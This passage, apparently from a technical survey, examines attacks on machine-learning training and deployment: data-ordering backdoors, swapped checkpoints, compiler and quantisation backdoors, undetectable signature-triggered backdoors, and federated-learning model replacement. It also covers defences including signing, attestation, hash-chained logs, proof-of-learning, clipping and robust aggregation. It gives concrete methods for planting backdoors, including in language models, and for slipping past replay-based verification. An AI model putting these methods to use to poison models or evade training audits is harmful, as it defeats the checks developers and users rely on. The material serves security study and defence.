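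In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) replaced the random order of the training data with a harmful one. Their attack trains its own small model on the same batches and uses it to rank the examples by loss. Reordering whole batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5 percent to between 78 and 80 percent, and moving examples between batches reduced it to roughly the level of random guessing. But reordering batches changed a text classifier's accuracy by less than one point.

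A developer would notice a collapse in accuracy, so a backdoor is the greater danger. To plant one, the attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then samples 300 batches of genuine images and supplies the one whose gradient is closest. That batch gives the model almost the same update, although none of its images contain the trigger. Three to five such batches were usually enough to plant the backdoor.

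With access to the model being trained, the attack succeeded at best 91 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with over 99 percent for ordinary poisoning. Without that access, the best result was 68 percent, and the success rate was 56 percent at the batch size that had given 91 percent. The successful trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image. A trigger of nine white lines worked at most 34 percent of the time.

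The dataset's hashes and labels would be correct in all these attacks. If the attacker only reorders examples, the number of times the model sees each one is correct too. The backdoor requires the attacker to repeat some examples and leave out others, which a log of every batch would reveal. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers record where the randomness in the order comes from. If a developer fixes a random seed before training, anyone can recalculate the order from it and compare it with the log, without retraining the model. The attacker must not be able to choose the seed, or he could try many and use the most harmful one.

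### Starting weights and checkpoints

An intruder can also sabotage training before it begins. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes an attack that rearranges the random initial values in a network's weight matrices. The attack kept a network that normally exceeds 98 percent accuracy on handwritten digits from getting above 50 percent. The loss looked normal during training, so the developer would see that the model was poor but not why.

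Most app developers start from a published model instead of random weights, and that model may already contain a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found with their file-path trigger that further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which clean training can even activate one, so the model behaves normally until a developer fine-tunes it. An audit of the fine-tuning data would not reveal either kind of backdoor.

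Long training runs save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. An intruder can replace any of these checkpoints with the weights of a poisoned model trained elsewhere, which *AI Integrity* (2026) calls a model swap attack. The report recommends signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development.

A signature does not prevent an intruder from restoring an old checkpoint. Suppose a developer finds poisoned examples, removes them, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the model saw them. The intruder could replace it with a checkpoint from the abandoned run, saved after the model had learned the backdoor. That checkpoint would carry the developer's signature, and the cleaned dataset would pass every audit. Phones face the same rollback problem with old models, so the training program also needs a protected record of which checkpoint is current.

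### Backdoors added or activated by conversion

After training, the developer compiles or quantises the model for phones. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a malicious version of a model compiler that adds a backdoor with a trigger detector to the program it produces. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. It does not exist in the data, the training code or the trained weights, so auditing them would miss it.

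The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, for example, the word "and" must appear at certain positions and be absent from others between them. An attacker can write a natural-sounding message that fits the pattern, or insert blank braille characters that look like spaces. In the demonstration, a filter for harmful content accepted a violent message that contained the trigger.

Clifford and colleagues argue that a defender could not find the trigger by searching, even if they knew its style. That is convincing for images, where the pattern has 300 bits of entropy (2³⁰⁰ possibilities), but less so for text, where it has only 22 bits (about 4.2 million). A phone that took 10 milliseconds per message could try every text pattern in about 12 hours. The defender would still have to guess the trigger's style, which could be anything.

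*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports a backdoor attack that uses official, unmodified compilers. These compilers preserve a model's decisions on ordinary inputs but can slightly change its calculations, and the attacker designs the model to exploit the difference. The backdoor trigger succeeded no more often than random guessing before compilation and every time afterwards.

Quantisation offers a similar opportunity. The attacker trains the model with two aims: the full-precision version must ignore the trigger, and a rounded copy must respond to it. The results below show how completely rounding can activate such a backdoor:

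- In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the trigger succeeded on 9 to 29 percent of CIFAR-10 images at full precision and 96 to 100 percent after 4-bit quantisation.
- *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports close to 100 percent success after standard 8-bit conversion with Google's TFLite or PyTorch Mobile. Four backdoor detectors missed the backdoor in the full-precision model.
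- *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the method from *Qu-ANTI-zation* and got over 90 percent at 8 bits.

An attacker who controls the quantisation tool can add a backdoor to a clean model by changing how its weights are rounded. If the tool rounds to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.14 should become 0.1, but a malicious tool could round it up to 0.2. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that makes many such changes and needs no training. The attack is harder at 8 bits than at 4 because the rounding steps are smaller, but it could still reach nearly 100 percent success.

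Testing the file that goes to phones is the obvious remedy, but current detectors work poorly on it. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five detectors on ordinary backdoored models. Only Neural Cleanse found the backdoors at full precision, and none found them after 8-bit quantisation, although the triggers still worked over 99 percent of the time. Detection is difficult partly because standard tools do not calculate gradients for quantised models. Conversion systems such as REOM might help defenders with this as much as they help attackers.

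A second team can also convert the model with its own copy of the tool and compare its file with the first team's. The files should normally match if both teams use the same version and settings, so a difference would expose a compromised tool. The comparison would not expose a backdoor that the official tool activates, because both copies of the tool would activate it.

### How guarantees made during training fail

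An intruder could disable the inner loop of adversarial training by setting the size of each step to zero. The program would still record ten steps and a limit of 8/255, but it would train on almost unaltered images, and the model would have little or no robustness. The developer can catch this by attacking the finished model with separately written code. If the test reuses the altered loop, the model will appear highly robust because the test's attacks will be just as weak.

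A more careful intruder could weaken the training loop only for stop signs. The average robustness across all signs would barely change, so the developer would need to test each category separately to detect the attack.

Deep Partition Aggregation fails in a different way. Its certificate assumes that each training example can affect only one of the 50 classifiers, but all 50 normally use the same training code. If that code contains Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss, every classifier learns the backdoor from clean data. When an input contains the trigger, all 50 may vote for the attacker's label. Applied correctly, the formula would then give the wrong answer a certificate of 24 or 25, the highest possible. Separately written training programs would make the classifiers more independent, but the programs would probably still share libraries and a compiler.

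The guarantee from randomised smoothing depends less on the training run, as explained earlier, but it doesn't cover a trigger that changes the input by more than the certified radius. The program that calculates the radius must also be genuine.

### Signed inputs, separate duties and attestation

The simplest safeguard is a signed list of everything that determines the trained model. It should contain hashes of the code, libraries, dataset, settings and starting weights, the random seed, and the version of each conversion tool. The training system checks each item against the list before training begins, and stops if anything differs. Small add-on files need signatures too, because the attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* uses only an adapter (a file of extra weights that modifies a model) and leaves the original model and the quantisation tool unchanged.

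*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on a sound classifier, rates common controls against wrong labels and backdoors. In its table, signing the files at each stage catches both, while monitoring overall accuracy catches neither. The rating for signing contradicts the paper's statement that no single control catches both.

Signing adds little overhead because hashing takes far less computation than training. But a signature identifies the approved file without showing what the file does. As Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *(A)iSpy*, a properly signed software package can still alter gradients and weights while it runs.

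Someone therefore has to review the code before signing it. Separation of duties prevents one person from both making and approving a change. For example, one engineer proposes a change to the loss function, another reviews it, and an automated system that neither controls builds and signs the program. Different staff should control the dataset, and another group should test the converted model. An intruder then has to compromise several accounts, but every reviewer may still miss a few malicious lines in a large library.

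The developer also needs evidence that the approved program was the one that ran. Training inside a TEE can supply it in four steps:

1. The hardware hashes the training program as it loads.
2. The program checks the data, settings and starting weights against the signed list.
3. It trains the model in protected memory.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the program and its inputs to the hash of the finished weights.

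The protected area must include the accelerators, because they do most of the calculation and an intruder could otherwise alter their results. The attestation statement is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it, as the Battering RAM attack on servers showed. A malicious program will also pass attestation if the reviewers approved it.

### Linking checkpoints and repeating the work

A log can link each checkpoint to the one before it with a chain of hashes:

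*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ checkpoint *i* ‖ batches used ‖ settings)

If an intruder swaps one checkpoint in a hash chain, its hash and all later hashes change. Restoring an old checkpoint also breaks the chain, because the next entry no longer follows from the latest one. The developer must keep the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot write, or the intruder could replace the whole chain undetected.

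The chain shows that nobody has changed the record since it was written, but not that the record was truthful to begin with. To check that, someone has to repeat the calculation. Repeating a whole run roughly doubles the computation, and the two results may not match. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and thousands of updates can magnify the differences.

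A developer who fixes the starting weights, seed, software, hardware and order of operations can often reproduce a training run exactly, though this usually slows training. Short segments are easier to repeat because small differences have less time to grow. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) say in *SciCheck* that two honest runs never produce the same weights, which is true in their setting because the runs start from different random weights.

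In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier reruns short segments of the training, starting from some of the checkpoints, and accepts small differences from the saved models. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) calls the sequence of saved models the training trajectory. The method was originally meant to prove ownership, on the assumption that a thief would have the final model but not the trajectory.

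Nguyen and colleagues cite two attacks that undermine that assumption by constructing records that pass the check with less work than honest training takes. The differences the check accepts help a forger, who can work backwards from a finished model and look for earlier checkpoints that lead close enough to it.

SciCheck makes this harder by requiring the trainer to publish a hash of the checkpoints after every epoch, or pass through the data. A random draw then selects segments to repeat. If a fraction *s* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is at least

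1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are false, a verifier that checks 44 segments will find the fraud 99 percent of the time. That falls to about 4 percent if only one segment in a thousand is false. These figures hold only if the trainer does not learn which segments the verifier will check until the whole run is recorded.

SciCheck also compares statistics about the gradients with those from the verifier's own run. The comparison exposed tampering that affected every step, but it did not detect invented runs that copied genuine statistics. SciCheck wrongly rejected at most 4.4 percent of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mostly because of the verifier's own run. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The test models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a phone's language model has.

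### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a similar idea on much larger models. Its system records every update in a signed chain and repeats a random 1 percent of them during training. Hashing billions of weights after each update would be slow, so the system first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the resulting short fingerprint. When the researchers tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, the system still detected the changes.

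The largest model had 2.02 billion parameters, about the size of a language model that runs on a phone. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These figures come from runs on two processors, where the system could do some of its work while the processors exchanged data. The researchers measured time and memory use over 100 million tokens, a small part of a normal training run, and tested detection on a model with 100 million parameters.

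They report near-certain detection of data changes large enough for known poisoning attacks, but their tests spread the changes evenly through training. Checking 1 percent of updates gives a 92 percent chance of catching at least one false update if there are 250, but only a 5 percent chance if there are five. Shumailov and colleagues needed three to five batches to plant a backdoor in a small image model. A checker can verify the whole batch order from the seed, but an intruder who altered the gradients in five updates would probably go undetected. Checking more updates would help but would take more computation.

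Replaying an update also detects only departures from the declared program. If that program includes the altered loss code, the replayed update will match the original exactly, and the alteration will go undetected.

The system is meant to convince outsiders who do not trust the trainer, but the trainer controls the computer that produces the record. Liu and Sharma therefore assume that he cannot copy or forge the obfuscated program that signs the record. Phone apps also use obfuscation to hide their models, and skilled attackers often defeat it. A developer who only wants to detect intruders has an easier task, because she can run the signing program on a separate computer that the training staff cannot access.

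Other methods avoid replay by testing whether the model briefly overfits examples it has just seen. Liu and Sharma point out that these tests can confirm that training used the declared data but cannot rule out that it also used undeclared examples.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program produced a particular result without revealing its private inputs. For training, the developer publishes hashes of the data and starting weights, then proves that running the declared algorithm on that data and those weights produces the finished weights. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the training, see the data or trust the developer's hardware. The proof covers every step, unlike a replay of randomly chosen steps, so an intruder could not avoid detection by changing only five updates.

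The calculation is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. At one second each, 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours, or about 230 days for a 2-billion-parameter model if the time grew in proportion to the model's size. This is a rough estimate, and faster methods or more computers could reduce it. The proofs also use exact integer arithmetic, so the developer must usually replace ordinary floating-point calculations with an approximation. For now, the proofs suit small classifiers better than language models.

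Even a perfect proof that covers only training cannot detect tampering that happens afterwards. Clifford and colleagues note, for example, that proof-of-learning would not detect ImpNet, a backdoor inserted during compilation. The developer would have to extend the proof to the converted file or protect the conversion separately.

### Undetectable backdoors

Tests on a finished model have theoretical as well as practical limits. Clifford and colleagues cite a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can edit a model's weights to create a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to detect, even for someone who can inspect every weight.

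An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a trigger from ordinary testing. The model misbehaves only when part of its input is a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see the misbehaviour, and random inputs would practically never contain a valid one. Hiding the signature check from someone who can read the weights is harder and requires further cryptographic techniques.

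No collection of tests can rule out such a backdoor, which is a strong reason to verify the training process. A complete training record could expose it, since weights edited after training would not follow from the recorded steps. The record must include the random starting weights, because otherwise an attacker might hide a backdoor in them and then train the model honestly.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that they are common or that most attackers could build one. Backdoors planted through poisoned data may also be easier to find, as the trigger searches in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* suggest. Tests are therefore still useful against outsiders who can only supply data. The main reason to protect the training process is the threat from insiders and intruders who can edit weights or code.

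### Faithful training on poisoned data

Protecting the training process does not prevent data poisoning. If the approved dataset contains the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a model trained faithfully on it will learn the backdoor, even though the hashes match, the replayed updates agree and a cryptographic proof is valid. The developer needs defences for both the data and the training process, as well as tests on the file that goes to phones.

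| Defence | Against evasion | Against poisoning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data side** | | | |
| Dataset hashes and source records | No effect | Stop changes after the review | Poison planted before the review; altered code, order or weights |
| Filters for suspicious examples | No effect | Remove some poisoned examples | Poison that looks natural; triggers created in memory |
| Partition vote | No effect | Limits the influence of a set number of examples | Altered code that all the classifiers share |
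| Adversarial training | Resists the kinds of change used in training | Not a reliable defence | Other kinds of change; a weakened inner loop |
| **Process side** | | | |
| Signed code, data and settings, with separate reviewers | Preserve the approved robust training | Stop unapproved changes to data or code | Poison or malicious code that reviewers approve |
| Attested training | Shows that the approved robust training ran | Shows that the approved program and data were used | Faults in what reviewers approved; broken hardware protection |
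| Linked logs with random replay | Probably expose a long-lasting change to the inner loop | Probably expose undeclared data if it affects many updates | A few altered updates; malicious declared code |
| Cryptographic proof | Proves that the declared robust training ran | Proves that training used only the declared data | Poison in that data; malicious declared code; later conversion |

An app developer who fine-tunes a public model can run more of these checks than a company that trains one from scratch. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes so little computing that the developer can repeat the whole run on a second computer that different staff control. Both runs would still start from the same public weights, so the developer has to rely on the original publisher for everything that happened before fine-tuning.

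## Training on and across phones

Some training happens on users' phones, where the developer doesn't control the code, settings or hardware. A phone can adapt a model to its owner, or many phones can train one model together.

### Personalising a model on one phone

Personalisation starts from a model the developer trained. The phone collects examples from its owner's behaviour, such as which suggestions the owner taps, and uses them to adjust some of the weights, often only those in the last layers. The examples can stay on the phone.

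Apple's Core ML lets software on the phone retrain a model's layers if the developer has marked the model as updatable and listed those layers as ones that may change. Apple's own three updatable models predict interactions, widget use and streaming bandwidth. Agyemang and colleagues found 11 copies of these models across Apple's systems. They point out that personalisation and tampering look the same at the file level because both replace weights.

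A phone could reduce this problem by keeping the publisher's signed model unchanged and storing the personal changes separately. It could then test the changed model on a few signed examples and return to the original if accuracy falls. The test would catch a failed or clumsily sabotaged update, but not a backdoor.

An attacker may not need access to the phone to influence training. If a message filter learns from incoming messages, strangers supply some of its training data. Huang and colleagues add that training exposes gradients, weight changes and the user's data while it runs. In July 2026, they described the security of on-device training as unexplored because research on phone models had covered only models that don't change after installation. That description seems fair for personalisation. Researchers have studied training across many phones much more closely, but mainly as a threat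 to the shared model.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, phones compute updates on local data and a server combines them. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, according to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current model.
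2. Each phone trains the model on its own data.
3. Each phone returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

A realistic federated learning system might have 10 million or more phones and pick 100 to 1,000 of them for each training round (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*).

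The server never receives the training examples, so it cannot clean them. Cleaning them would not be enough, because a hostile participant also controls the training on his phone. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues assume that he can choose the examples, change the training settings, edit the finished weights and adapt his method from round to round. The frameworks they examined did not verify that a phone had trained correctly.

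### Model replacement

A hostile participant who merely trains on poisoned examples has little effect, because the server averages his update with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this by enlarging the update before sending it. The server calculates the new shared model *G*′ from the old one, *G*, as

*G*′ = *G* + (η/*n*)(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₘ)

Here *n* is the total number of participants, *m* is the number in this round, each *U* is one participant's update, and η controls how far the model moves. The attacker first trains a backdoored model, *X*, that still does its normal job well. He then sends

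*U* = (*n*/η)(*X* − *G*)

The server multiplies this by η/*n*, which undoes the enlargement. Late in training, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so *G*′ is approximately *X*.

For example, suppose the server takes the simple average of 100 updates, one weight is currently 0.50, and the attacker wants it to be 0.60. Sending a change of 0.10 would move the weight by only 0.001, so he has to send a change of 10 to move it to 0.60.

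The researchers tested an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor with about 80,000, and multiplied the attacker's update by 100 in both. They trained the classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and the word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These triggers occur in ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input when someone uses the model.

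A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing the model's accuracy on its main task. The backdoor then faded as the other phones continued training, but even a weak one in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted late in training lasted longest. In the image tests, the backdoor also lasted longer because only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature.

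In repeated attacks on the word predictor, 8 hostile participants out of 80,000 achieved an average success rate of 50 percent. The paper gives two figures for the number ordinary data poisoning would need, 400 in the introduction and 2.5 percent, or about 2,000, in the results. By either figure, attackers needed far fewer phones when they controlled the training process.

### Limiting the size of each update

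Norm clipping limits this power by shrinking any update that is too long. If ‖Δ‖ is the ℓ₂ length of an update Δ and the limit is *M*, the server replaces Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/*M*)

An update shorter than *M* stays the same, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length *M*. If attackers control *k* of the *n* updates in an equally weighted average, those updates can together move the model by at most *kM*/*n* in that round.

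Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which limits the size of each participant's update, on a handwriting dataset from 3,383 people, with 30 taking part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. With one hostile participant in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. At that limit, the hostile update could move the model by at most 3/30, or 0.1, per round. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model helped.

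The limit worked partly because 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Where honest updates vary more, a limit high enough to leave them unchanged also lets the attacker send larger updates. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 images from 90 to 26 percent. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded about 60 to 70 percent of the time.

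Clipping limits the length of each update, but several small hostile updates can add up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could still plant some backdoors despite clipping and added noise when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were hostile. Stricter limits and more noise stopped the attack but also made the word predictor much less accurate.

### Medians and distance-based rules

The server can replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme updates. If five phones send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 for one weight, the average is 10.16 but the median is 0.2. A trimmed mean instead removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.

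Krum compares whole updates. If up to *f* of *n* participants may be hostile, it adds up the distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

The figures below show how much each rule lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. They come from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who trained models on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

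| Rule | Assumption about hostile participants | Accuracy without an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 86.6% | One enlarged update can dominate |
| Clipped average | Too few for their limited updates to add up | 86.6% | Repeated small changes |
| Median | Fewer than half | 84.2% | Ignores what only a minority of phones learn |
| Trimmed mean | No more than the number of values removed at each end | 86.6% | The server has to guess that number |
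| Krum | Fewer than about half | 46.9% | Discards all but one update |
| Multi-Krum | Fewer than about half | 86.2% | A hostile update can resemble the honest ones |

These rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another, but updates can differ because each phone trains on its owner's data. If only 40 of 100 phones have examples of a word, the other 60 may report no change to its weights. The median is then zero, so the model learns nothing about the word. This may help explain why median aggregation reduced the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor from 19.3 to 16.2 percent without any attack.

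Krum can even help an attacker. Because honest updates scatter widely, Krum is likely to choose a backdoored model that the attacker has kept close to the current one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of hostile participants was enough for this attack, and that the attacker didn't need to enlarge the update because Krum does not average updates.

### Realistic numbers of attackers

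Many studies of these attacks assume that a fifth or more of the participants are hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for a large service. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent a practical maximum for an attacker who only alters phones' data, and 0.01 percent for one who takes control of phones and edits their updates. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging at those rates.

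| Dataset | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of phones | Edited updates from 0.01% of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Plain averaging can lose 10 points of accuracy when one phone in 10,000 is hostile, which is serious even though the researchers call the method highly robust. The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Even with 1 percent of participants hostile, attacks on robust aggregation rules, including clipping, reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in most settings. The tests covered only attacks that lower general accuracy, so they do not show whether the same defences stop backdoors.

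Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They selected participants at random and gave phones different data, speeds and connections. Under these conditions, attacks became less stable, and several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model. They assumed that 1 to 10 percent of phones were hostile, which is still generous to the attacker, since 1 percent of Gboard's installations would be 10 million phones.

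Random selection mainly hinders attacks that need many rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the phones each round, a given phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in all of the next five. But model replacement needs only one round. With 10 million phones, 1,000 per round and 10,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 63 percent chance of taking part at least once. Clipping removes the advantage of a single enormous update, so it is valuable even if hostile phones are rare.

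Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues listed, only three offered aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning, such as Krum.

Low estimates of the share of hostile participants depend on keeping out fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who assume that the service can detect fake accounts, put the cost of buying a phone to root at about $25, so buying 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices fake participants at $1 each and compromised ones at $100. In its simulation with clipping and about 3,400 honest participants, 170 compromised phones cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.03 points, while 1,458 fake participants cost $1,458 and reduced it by 17.04 points. A service that accepts anyone therefore needs hardware attestation, or another check that each participant is a real phone, as well as a good rule for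 combining updates.

### Secure aggregation

An individual update can reveal information about the owner's data, such as words typed on the phone. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common method, each pair of phones shares a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 10:

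- A sends 2 + 7 + 4 = 13.
- B sends 5 − 7 + 10 = 8.
- C sends −1 − 4 − 10 = −15.

The total is 6, the same as 2 + 5 − 1, because the random numbers cancel. Real systems use a separate random number for every weight and wrap results around at a fixed maximum, so each message looks random. If a phone disconnects, its numbers no longer cancel, and the remaining phones must help the server remove them.

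Secure aggregation hides hostile updates as well as honest ones. If C enlarges its update to −100, the server receives an unusual total but cannot tell which phone caused it. It also cannot clip that update, compare it with others or calculate the median update. The server could instruct each phone to clip its own update, but a hostile phone would skip this step.

One compromise is for the server to divide 1,000 phones into 20 groups of 50 and inspect only the group totals. It can then discard a suspicious group, but doing so loses up to 49 honest updates, and the server learns more about each phone from group totals than it would from one total for all 1,000.

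### Proofs about hidden updates

A phone can instead prove that its hidden update is within the limit:

1. The phone sends a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the update without revealing it.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update is no longer than *M*.
3. It proves that the masked message sent for aggregation contains the same update.
4. The server includes only messages with valid proofs in the total.

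The third step prevents a phone from proving that a harmless update is short and then sending a different one. The proof has to cover every weight, so it takes more work for larger models. In 2019, Sun and colleagues considered efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem. Even an efficient proof would protect only as well as clipping does, because a short update can still carry part of a backdoor.

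### Attested server code

The server can also combine updates inside a TEE. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design, which uses server TEEs and open-source code so that outsiders can verify how the service handles data. The paper argues that secure aggregation between phones is hard to scale to very large groups and is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many. For example, an operator who controls 999 of 1,000 participants can subtract their known updates from the total and learn the last one.

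The phone must check the server before sending anything. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a system for collecting statistics from phones, lists three checks:

- The hash of the program running in the TEE matches the one published with the source code.
- The settings used to start the program are valid.
- The TEE itself generated its part of the encryption key exchange.

If all three checks succeed, the phone can encrypt its data so that only the approved program can read it. In training, this program could decrypt each update, clip it, compare it with the others and release only a noisy average. The operator would never see an individual update, which would largely remove the conflict between privacy and inspection.

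Phones then have to trust the server's hardware. This is a serious assumption because the design is meant to protect users from the operator, who usually has physical access to the machines or hires a company that does. The Battering RAM attack required such access. The published code also needs independent review, as it does in attested central training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests keeping most of the server's software outside the TEE and running only functions such as secure aggregation inside it, which would leave less code to review.

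### Replayed updates

Clipping does not stop an attacker from submitting the same update repeatedly. Suppose a server receives 100 equally weighted updates, so each one makes up 1 percent of the average. If the server accepts one of them 20 more times, the total rises to 120 and that update accounts for 21 of them:

21/120 = 17.5%

Each copy of the update is within the length limit, but together the copies have 17.5 times the intended influence. The attacker might repeat his own poisoned update or resend an honest user's message, which would give that user's data too much weight. He might also save an update and replay it in a later round, which would push the model towards an earlier state.

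With the masking method above, a copied message would make the total wrong, because its random numbers would no longer cancel. An attacker can avoid this by joining the round under 21 identities and masking the same update correctly each time. The server would not see that the 21 updates were identical.

A server can prevent both kinds of replay by adding freshness checks to each round:

1. It signs the round number, a nonce and the hash of the current model. Each phone checks the signature and refuses a round older than its last one.
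2. It gives each selected phone a one-time participation token for that round, after checking that the phone is genuine.
3. The phone links its update to the round number, nonce, model hash and token with a signature or authentication code, so nobody can move the update to another round.
4. The server marks the token as used in the same operation that accepts the update. It rejects any later copy, and all tokens from that round expire when the round ends.

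A phone that loses its connection before receiving confirmation may resend an update that already arrived. The server should confirm receipt again without counting the update twice. If several machines receive updates, they need a shared record of used tokens. If a federated round of 100 phones had the token-reuse fault that Dittmar and colleagues found in Apple's servers, one update could count five times and make up 5/104, or 4.8 percent, of the average.

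The token need not reveal who owns the phone, because the server can issue it with a blind signature. But the server must allow each genuine phone only one token per round, or an attacker can collect 21 of them.

### Late updates

In a system with fixed rounds, the server can reject late updates. This makes replay easier to prevent but excludes people with slow phones or poor connections, so the model may work less well for them. Asynchronous training lets more of these people take part by accepting updates as they arrive, including some based on older versions of the model.

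If the server accepted only updates from the current round, it would reject those honest updates. It has to accept updates from a range of versions, such as the last ten, and store every used token from that period. Each token must include the version the server issued it for, or an attacker could label an old update as recent.

An attacker can also save unused tokens and use them together. If he uses 20 in one batch of 100 updates, he controls 20 percent of the average without replaying anything. A server can reduce this by giving late updates less weight. For example, if updates that are three versions old count a quarter as much as current ones, his 20 updates have a combined weight of 5, which is 5/85, or 5.9 percent, of the total when the other 80 are current. Honest owners of slow phones lose influence too, so it may be fairer to limit how many unused tokens a phone can hold.

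### Training inside a phone's TEE

A phone can run the training program in its own TEE and attest to the result. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) cites *PPFL*, a design for federated learning with TEEs. Such a design can keep the model, gradients and updates out of the normal world. If the TEE is secure and the server accepts only attested updates, the design can also stop a participant from enlarging an update or changing the loss.

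TrustZone's secure world usually has only 10 to 32 MB of memory available, which is a major obstacle to training a model inside it. A MobileNet with 4 million 32-bit weights needs about 16 MB for the weights and another 16 MB for their gradients, enough to fill even the top of that range. The phone also has to store the intermediate results needed to calculate the gradients.

The phone could train one layer at a time, which takes longer. It could also train only the last layer, which has about 1 million weights in a MobileNet with 1,000 categories and would need about 8 MB for weights and gradients. The normal world could then run the earlier layers, but an attacker there would see those layers' outputs and could change them before they entered the TEE.

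Training also takes roughly three times the computation of inference for each example, because the program must also work backwards through the network. Without an accelerator in the TEE, training could take a long time and use a lot of power, though a phone can train overnight while charging. ASGARD, TZ-LLM and FlexServe run inference, so their small overheads do not show how large the overhead of protected training would be.

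Attested training still cannot detect false training data, so an attacker can type misleading sentences or mislabel photographs before the TEE receives them. The accuracy losses above suggest that this attack is weaker than editing the update directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how much data each phone contributes was highly effective against altered data, and a training program in the TEE could enforce that limit.
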